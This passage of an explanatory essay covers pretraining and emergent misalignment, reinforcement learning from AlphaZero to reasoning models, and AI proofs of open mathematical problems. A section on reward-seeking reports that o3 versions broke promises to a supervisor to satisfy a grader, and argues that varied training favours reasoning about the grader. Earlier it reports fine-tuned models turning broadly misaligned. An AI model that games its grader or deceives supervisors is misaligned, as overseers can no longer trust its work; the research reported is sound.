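Anyone can check that the hostile answers are absent from the fine-tuning data. Pretraining data does contain similar material, because the web has plenty of villains, extremists and sarcastic bad advice. Rogers and Luccioni's warning applies here, since "not trained for" can mean that the relevant text came in at an earlier stage. The unnamed cities are similar, because the model learned the location of Paris in pretraining and only the link to City 50337 was new. Relative to all the data, both cases look like new combinations, in which an assistant takes on a villain's behaviour or a made-up name acquires a real city's properties. Neither requires a new procedure, although nobody has traced how gradient descent combines thousands of distances into one location.

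If pretraining supplies the behaviour, changing the pretraining text should change the result. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in their pretraining text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each base model two sets of scenarios, each scenario with two options, and counted how often it chose the misaligned option. The artificial documents covered situations like those in only one of the sets.

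| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Pretraining text about AI affects how a model behaves when it is told that it is an AI. But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, every one became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining text gave consistent protection. Even the model pretrained on a lot of text about good AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. This is evidence against the idea that emergent misalignment comes mainly from stories about evil machines. The broader persona account could still be right, because the filter targeted text about AI and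 other non-human minds and left human villains in the data.

Askin and colleagues controlled the data more closely by using an invented language. Every task had two acceptable answers, one of which they labelled "misaligned". They pretrained small models on different mixtures of the two, trained them to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then fine-tuned them to give the misaligned answer for one task and topic. For the easiest task, misaligned answers on other topics rose by 15 to 18 percentage points whatever the mixture. For the hardest, the increase grew from about 7 points to 15 as the share of misaligned answers in pretraining rose from 32.5 to 100 per cent. Misaligned answers in pretraining can therefore make misbehaviour spread further, but every mixture contained at least 32.5 per cent of them, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when there are none.

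A more direct test would be to remove the villains from a language model's pretraining text and see whether training the model on bad advice still made it broadly misaligned. Vetter and colleagues proposed filtering out the kind of documents they had found, but lacked the computing budget to try it.

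## Reinforcement learning from AlphaZero to reasoning models

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from its own scored attempts. The attempts improve as the system does, and can eventually include things nobody has done before.

### Programs that learn by playing themselves

The best-known cases are game programs from DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo calculated that a human would play that move about once in 10,000 times. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports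 that people still discuss the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

AlphaGo had learned from human games, so its moves might have depended on them. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games and started with only random weights and the rules of Go. It went on to beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

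AlphaZero's network takes in a position and gives a probability p for each move, along with a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and spends more of its effort on moves that turn out well. The share of effort that each move receives, π, is usually a better guide than the network's first impression. AlphaZero chooses its moves from π until the game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

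(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

The first term improves the prediction of the result. The second moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search, and the third is weight decay. Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 1 per cent, but the search finds that it works and uses 60 per cent of its simulations on it. Training raises the network's probability towards 60 per cent, so the network learns to suggest immediately a move that previously took a search to find. The next search starts from this improved network and can find even better moves.

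### Training data that a system makes for itself

AlphaZero trained on its own games, so its best ideas are literally in its training data. It is more useful to compare those ideas with what its developers gave it, which was little more than the rules and a way to tell who had won. That included no openings, strategic advice or examples of good play.

People have known the rules of chess for centuries without finding all the best moves, even though the rules determine the best move in every position, just as the modulus determines the answer to every sum in modular addition. AlphaZero learned to find strong moves through search and from the results of its games. Its skill is therefore absent from the data that people gave it, although much of that skill could still be a rediscovery of what chess players already knew. Earlier research had found many familiar human concepts in its network.

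### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that were missing from human chess. They began with positions where two late versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves.

1. For each idea, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with weaker lines from its search. They looked for a direction in the network's activity that was at least as strong at each step of the chosen line as at the same step of the weaker ones. Among the directions that met this condition, they favoured those that used few neurons.
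2. They found other positions that illustrated the idea and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in such positions. They kept the idea only if this version then improved on the rest. This test, together with the requirement that the earlier version start out weak, removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
3. They checked whether they could reconstruct the direction more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those that remained.

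Some evidence suggests that AlphaZero's games contain more for the network to represent than human games do. On 17,184 positions from each source, the activity in one late layer varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The positions themselves were about equally varied. The number of directions is only a rough guide to the number of ideas, because a direction need not correspond to anything a player would recognise.

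In the more convincing test, four top grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried to solve puzzles based on the ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and tried new ones based on the same ideas. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
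| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster saw only 12 to 16 puzzles at each stage. Together they solved about 13 of 52 before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. The improvement was substantial, but the study had no control group that practised on other puzzles, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters might also have learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

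Judging by their comments, AlphaZero's ideas look like new combinations of familiar chess ideas rather than wholly new ones. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated the bishop, whereas the grandmaster moved the bishop directly to the retreat square. Players already knew this kind of provocation, but here the pawn move weakened the black king, which later allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and continue developing pieces. Human players normally sacrifice a queen for an immediate attack or a forced win. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero often combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles, giving less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity.

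### Rewarding a language model for right answers

AlphaZero began with random weights, but a reasoning model begins as a base model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human text. Developers give it problems with answers that a program can check and reward it when the final answer is right. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. If attempt i receives reward rᵢ, training strengthens or weakens it according to

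Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in eight is right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right attempt gets a value of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. Training makes everything in the right attempt more likely, including the steps that led to the answer.

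If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. This happens in 96 per cent of groups for a problem that the base model solves 0.5 per cent of the time, and in every group for a problem it never solves. Because the method can only reinforce solutions that the model already produces at least occasionally, it may be making existing abilities more reliable rather than adding new ones.

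### When base models catch up

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A base model that solves a problem in 0.5 per cent of attempts fails 256 times in a row with probability 0.995²⁵⁶, or 28 per cent, so its pass@256 is 72 per cent. A problem can therefore seem far too hard for a model given one attempt, even though the model can solve it given more.

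Yue and colleagues used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning did much better than their base models at small k, but the base models tended to catch up at large k. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Six reinforcement learning methods gave similar results. In contrast, fine-tuning a model on solutions from a stronger one could teach it new patterns of reasoning.

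An invented example shows how a better model can fall behind its base model. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 30 per cent of the time and the second 0.5 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on the first problem to 95 per cent, but the model stops trying the unusual approach that solved the second. The table gives the average pass@k for the two problems.

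| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 48% |
| 4 | 39% | 50% |
| 16 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 86% | 50% |

Large values of k, however, can make the base model look more capable than it is. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning in a sample of correct answers. A more basic problem is that a base model gives almost any text some tiny probability, including the proof of a theorem nobody has proved. With no limit on k, it could produce almost anything, so the claim that it can already do something is meaningful only for a number of attempts that someone could actually make.

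Greater reliability on each step can also amount to a new ability on a longer task, because errors compound. Raising the success rate per step from 50 to 95 per cent raises the chance of completing 20 steps from about one in a million to 36 per cent. Reinforcement learning might therefore make a practically impossible task manageable without teaching any new step.

### Abilities that two words can bring out

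In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that base models can already reason. They chose the first two tokens of a model's answer and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model, they used a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay". This opening raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematical problems, from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a version trained with reinforcement learning. A different opening raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 72 to 87 per cent.

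In the paper's own training runs, reinforcement learning made these openings much more common. The probability that Olmo opened with "Okay" rose from 14 to 65 per cent. After the first two tokens, the trained and base models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text, so on these problems reinforcement learning mostly changed how the model began its responses.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the text that followed "Okay" in the training data. The word opened 83 per cent of the artificial examples of reasoning in a late stage of Olmo's pretraining. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that stage and trained the model again, opening a response with "Chicken" raised accuracy to 37.2 per cent. The same opening gave 2.4 per cent in the model trained on the unedited data.

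*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed an earlier finding that a Qwen model specialised in mathematics can improve even when its rewards are random numbers. Random numbers contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from what the model could already do. The kinds of attempt a model makes most often collect the most rewards by chance, so training reinforces them, which helps only if they are good. When Clay and colleagues trained an Olmo model with random rewards on 100 mathematical problems, its accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 86 to about 32 per cent.

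Choosing well among existing methods can itself be a skill. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose among strategies from its pretraining data depending on the problem, and that improving those strategies is sometimes less important than choosing among them.

These results don't show how the base models learned to reason. Olmo's pretraining data included synthetic reasoning text that other models had presumably written. If those models were trained with reinforcement learning, Olmo had already learned some of what they gained from it before the experiment began. A modern base model is therefore an awkward starting point for measuring what reinforcement learning can add.

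### Combinations that only training produced

A team at Nvidia replied to Yue and colleagues in 2025 that most experiments stop too soon. Using a method called ProRL, the team continued reinforcement learning for much longer on a wide variety of tasks. The model solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. In another reply, Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models individual functions f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)). The models learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning, and the skill carried over to new settings.

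In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with small models and two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Qu fine-tuned models on one or both operations, sometimes including solved combinations, and then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined the two. The table shows each model's chance of solving a new problem at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and in a single attempt afterwards.

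| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B, 64 attempts before | Qwen3-1.7B, 1 attempt after | Gemma-3-1B, 64 attempts before | Gemma-3-1B, 1 attempt after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 3% | 17% | 2% | 23% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18% | 45% | 63% | 98% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

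In several rows, the model solved far more problems in one attempt after reinforcement learning than in 64 attempts before it. Training therefore did more than help the model find solutions it could already reach within 64 attempts. The most striking result is for the Gemma model that had learned F and G only separately, which solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each before reinforcement learning and almost half of them on the first attempt afterwards.

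Gemma succeeded where Qwen did not because it already solved a few problems before reinforcement learning, which gave training something to reward. The training logs show that it could solve six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Solving six problems in 128,000 total attempts counts as already having the ability only in a very loose sense of "ability".

Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on the base model. If the model can already produce complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has mastered the necessary basic skills but rarely combines them, training can teach it to do so, provided it sometimes succeeds. If it lacks those skills, it probably needs more examples first.

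This is a sensible way to reconcile the evidence, but Qu's results support one half of it better than the other. Whether a model had ever produced a complete solution predicted its improvement well, but its skill at the primitives predicted it less well. The Qwen model that was near-perfect at F and G learned nothing, while the models that had seen G only inside combinations improved despite failing almost every test of G alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the primitives improves the forecast.

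### Rewards for partial success

If a lack of complete solutions is what holds training back, partial credit should help. Clay and colleagues tested this on a problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

One problem is to count the pairs of integers (x, y) between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights got this right 3.9 per cent of the time. Training that rewarded only the final answer raised its success rate to 10 per cent. When another language model also gave credit for each of five steps towards the solution, the rate rose to 92 per cent. Some of the successful attempts combined partial steps into valid solutions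 that differed from the researchers' reference solution.

Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model's pass@k. The result doesn't quite show that, because a success rate of 3.9 per cent already gives a pass@64 of 92 per cent. It does show that the kind of reward can greatly affect how much a model learns from rare successes. They also trained a version of the model away from the right answer until it never gave it. Partial credit raised that version's average reward, but its success rate stayed at zero.

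Partial credit also brings in outside information. The judge had a list of the important steps, so the reward revealed part of the method, whereas a right-or-wrong check reveals only the answer. Clay and colleagues trained and tested the model on a single problem, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could solve others.

AlphaZero could improve on random play without partial credit because it played against itself. An opponent of equal strength gives a player both wins and losses at every level of skill, so the results remain informative. Its search also provided a better training target for each move. A language model working on a fixed set of hard problems has neither advantage unless its developers supply something similar, such as problems that gradually become harder.

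### Skills that do not combine by themselves

Even when a model has the primitives, practising them separately may not help it combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared single-step and multi-step practice on operations that programmers use to organise data. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to give [1, 2, 4, 3]. A multi-step task might then delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, to give [2, 5, 4, 3].

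Reinforcement learning on single steps made models better at those steps but little or no better at tasks that combined several operations. Training on the longer tasks made models better at those tasks and usually at the single steps too. The results were similar in three model families and in a small test of calling external software tools.

He and colleagues explain this with a bound on the failure rate for a task of T steps:

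failure rate ≤ C × ε,

where ε is the error rate on single-step training tasks. C measures how much more often a situation comes up in longer tasks than in training. Suppose ε is 1 per cent and T is 20. If training covers every situation in proportion to its use, C is 20 and the model fails at most 20 per cent of the time. But suppose one situation makes up 10 per cent of the steps in longer tasks and only 0.1 per cent of the training tasks. C is then at least (20 × 0.1) / 0.001, or 2,000, and the bound guarantees nothing. Passing the result of an insertion to a deletion is such a situation, because single-step training rarely or never includes it.

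The models trained on longer tasks handled longer sequences than those in their training, but improved only modestly on tasks that required new skills, such as working with points in several dimensions or turning a story about medical appointments into a data structure. This fits Qu's proposal that a model that lacks the necessary primitives needs to acquire them before reinforcement learning can help much.

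### Strategies that work everywhere

Varied training can favour a skill that no single task requires. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to translate into a range of little-used languages, rewarding it for translations that resembled the correct ones. Each sentence to translate came with dictionary entries, translated sentences and passages from grammar books. On five new languages from other families, the model's translations were still poor, but they scored 0.27 for similarity to the correct translation, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the base model and 0.09 for a model fine-tuned on correct translations. The fine-tuned model was better on the languages used in training, scoring 0.60 against 0.52. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it those particular languages, while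 reinforcement learning taught more about using the reference material.

The same pressure could favour a less welcome strategy, working out what the grader will reward. In an invented example, a trick for one kind of task starts out 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader, and every 100 training updates that reward a strategy double how common it is. After 1,000 updates on that one kind of task, both strategies have doubled ten times, so the trick is still 100 times as common. If the 1,000 updates are instead split evenly among ten kinds of task, each with its own equally common trick, each trick doubles only once. Reasoning about the grader works on all ten kinds, so it still doubles ten times and ends up about five times as common as any of the tricks.

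*Physics of RL*, a post that analyses a simple mathematical model, also concludes that even a very rare tendency to seek reward can become dominant if training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. Researchers could use such measurements to test arguments like this one.

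*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the developers and the grader favour the same behaviour. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of each version on artificial documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

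| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences about programming style more than those of users or developers. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little during training. In a separate test, training an open OpenAI model to cheat for reward raised the average effect of the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

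Højmark and colleagues followed a single run, so they could not tell whether the variety of its tasks caused the change. The effect also may not be general. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, but that explanation is untested.

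If the finding for o3 is right, the training run produced a behaviour that o3's developers had not asked for and its rewards did not specify. Pretraining text often discusses tests, examiners and how developers train AI, so the model could have learned the idea of a grader there. It still had to connect that idea to its own tasks, and any attempt that succeeded this way earned the same reward as an honest solution.

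## AI proofs of open mathematical problems

Developers train reasoning models on much of the published mathematical literature, so a right answer to a textbook question is weak evidence that a model can produce anything new. Open problems are a better test because the training data can't contain a proof that nobody has found. Proofs are also much easier to check than to find. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

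The test can fail when a problem thought to be open has already been solved. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto announced that he and Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 to solve a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, someone else pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. An overlooked solution is much less likely for a famous problem, because specialists know its history well.

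### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance within the grid and then shrinking the grid until that distance became 1. For example, a point well inside a large grid has 12 others at a distance of 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². Each pair belongs to two points, so this gives almost 6n pairs. A distance of √1105 gives 32 neighbours and almost 16n pairs, but it needs a larger grid. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs is about

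n^(1 + C/log log n),

where C is a constant. As n grows, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that this happens with every arrangement of points, and most experts believed him.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the conjecture during tests on a collection of Erdős's problems. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. Nine mathematicians simplified the proof and gave their individual opinions of it in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

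The construction treats the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, called Gaussian integers, 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives

(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5,

which is exactly 1 away from zero. Other primes that factor in this way, such as 13 and 17, give more numbers of length 1, and each of these numbers can connect many pairs of points. Erdős's grid keeps the same number system and uses more and more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. In simplified form, the argument is as follows.

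1. Take a number system in which 101 factors into f matched pairs, instead of the single pair it has in the Gaussian integers. If there are k + 1 ways to choose factors from each pair, there are (k + 1)ᶠ combinations.
2. These combinations fall into h classes, so at least (k + 1)ᶠ/h of them are in the same class. They yield at least that many different numbers of length 1.
3. Each number in the system has f coordinates, each of them a point in the plane. Collect the numbers whose coordinates are all below some limit, and plot only one coordinate of each.
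4. In the systems used here, a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. Adding it to a collected number therefore moves every coordinate by only 1, and enough of the results stay within the limit.

The number of points and the number of partners per point both grow exponentially with f. If there are n = Aᶠ points with an average of Bᶠ partners each, and B is greater than 1, then

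Bᶠ = n^δ, with δ = log B / log A.

As an invented example, let A be 1,000,000 and B be 2. When f is 10, there are 10⁶⁰ points with 1,024 partners each. When f is 20, there are 10¹²⁰ points with about a million partners each. In both cases δ is 0.05, so the exponent doesn't shrink as the arrangement grows. This works only if h grows slowly enough, which it does in certain infinite sequences of number systems, called class field towers, that number theorists already knew about. The version with 101 gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since refined the construction to reach 0.014.

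Alon and colleagues trace most of the ingredients to earlier work.

| Ingredient | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Points taken from a number system | Erdős's grid |
| Combining small primes and comparing classes | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, on the classes themselves |
| Infinite class field towers | Golod and Shafarevich |
| Towers in which chosen primes factor completely | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
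| Grids of points from such towers | Lenstra, on codes; Litsyn and Tsfasman, on packing spheres |

They consider it new to let the size of the number system grow without limit for this purpose. OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's written reasoning, in which the model writes that "number fields deserve a closer look". Arul Shankar observes that in most of this reasoning the model tries to build a counterexample rather than prove the conjecture, and that it went through many ideas quickly before settling on the crucial one. A model's written reasoning can differ from its computation, as it did when Claude explained how it did addition, but here it at least records which approaches the model tried.

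### Nine opinions of one proof

According to Sawin, people missed the construction because the natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to choose another number system and use more primes. Every system then gives essentially the same bound as the grid, so there is no apparent reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of using larger and larger systems, but he considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work. Hardly anyone met all four of the conditions that Thomas Bloom thinks a solver had to meet: spending serious time on the problem, trying to disprove something Erdős believed, persisting with other number systems and knowing the relevant parts of class field theory.

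The nine differ more on how original the result is. Shankar gives the model the most credit, describing current models as "capable of having original ingenious ideas", though he also finds this proof very human. Noga Alon calls it an outstanding achievement that uses number theory elegantly and cleverly. Daniel Litt finds it clever and natural, and compares it to the few other well-known problems that mathematicians solved with a short argument. Tsimerman says nothing in the final solution is all that surprising, but warns that proofs always look more obvious once they are finished.

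Other judgements are more reserved. Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the construction was a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own, and he notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Victor Wang points out that sequences of ever larger systems had already been decisive in other areas. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of experts like the one that studied the model's counterexample would have found one if they had spent as long looking for it. She adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group. Being told to look for a counterexample would also have given those experts a valuable hint.

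Tim Gowers uses hints to measure how hard a proof is to find. His rough formula is

difficulty = 2ᵏ + t,

where k is the length in bits of the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct the proof, and t is the time they would then need. Without the hints, they could try all 2ᵏ possible series, which is about a million for 20 bits and 10¹⁸ for 60. "Look for a counterexample" takes only one bit, but it counts for more because so few people expected one. Gowers guesses that this proof needs fairly few hints, and far fewer than Guth and Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distances, which introduced several surprising ideas. He had first thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, since he could imagine a computer finding one without deep insight. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals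 of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation.

These opinions are mostly compatible. The proof combined known parts in a new way, and the nine disagree about how closely related those parts were. Later work suggests the combination was useful. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

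### Hundreds of results at once

Gowers expected AI to solve many more problems soon, including some that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked. In August OpenAI announced ten further results from a model called Astra. In September it released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, which started a dispute about how much of the work humans had done, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

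On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, the kind of success that had reassured Gowers. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

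One of the most important results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is about a function whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that these real parts are all exactly 1/2. In October OpenAI's model proved that none of them is above 7/8. The number of primes up to x therefore differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For the approximately 280 trillion primes below 10¹⁶, this allows an error of roughly 100 trillion, while the full hypothesis allows only about 100 million.

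The 199-page paper on this result introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers without certain factors, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one commenter who rated its originality as "nothing much", with a question mark. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving this result without also proving the full hypothesis. If both are right, largely familiar methods were enough to prove much more than experts had thought possible.

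Another paper dealt with Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which is whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. An example is y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3 and y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. They had hoped to extend that result to fractions by finding a formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find a suitable one. The model's proof doesn't need such a formula, which suggests that the model did more than follow the usual plan. However, the proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

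In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson refers to "clever new ideas" throughout the release and expects mathematicians to find many uses for these ideas once they understand them.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the 3-SAT problem that computer scientists had used to show that many other problems are hard. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether n variables, each either true or false, can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice of values takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

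The new algorithm needs about

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog that Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch write. The factor that multiplies n shrinks to zero, so no fixed c can be right. But it shrinks very slowly. Leaving out the constant hidden by the O, it is about 0.7 for a million variables and still about 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is also enough to refute the hypothesis, and Anthropic later released its own paper.

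Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. OpenAI also arranged for Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, to study its proof with Ryan Williams. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary refutation. According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), they say that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT was invaluable for exploring definitions and approaches. Their proof shows that refuting the hypothesis didn't require advanced machinery. But Mazor and Pass already knew that the hypothesis was false, so their success doesn't show that people would soon have refuted it without AI.

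In this case the model's output is a method that no published text had described. It is not quite a new procedure in the sense used for the small networks, where researchers found the method in the network's own computation, because a model can write down an algorithm that it doesn't use.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version that covers many similar functions. Maier, in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), notes that the proof was presented as Lean code and a four-page note rather than a conventional paper. Claude's attempts at a readable version had come to more than 250,000 pages.

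The Lean code has about 17.4 million lines, and people checked it within a day or so. Torres, in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), relates the checks to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

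Lean's users confirmed that the code proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis. Aaronson, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), adds that mathematicians had not needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while they had retracted several without one. (His title is a joke at the expense of the 2021 phrase.)

Experts can say much less about where the ideas came from. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which suggests that it combines a very large number of known results. But a proof of that size could also contain many new ideas. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Maksym Radziwill of New York University objected that the proof doesn't explain at all why the result is true, which is what mathematicians want to know. Until people can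 explain the proof, nobody can say which of its ideas are new.

### VP ≠ VNP and matrix multiplication

Three days later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own the same day. The conjecture compares two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table. Leslie Valiant conjectured that for the permanent, the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's width, n. Anthropic's proof shows that it takes at least

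exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

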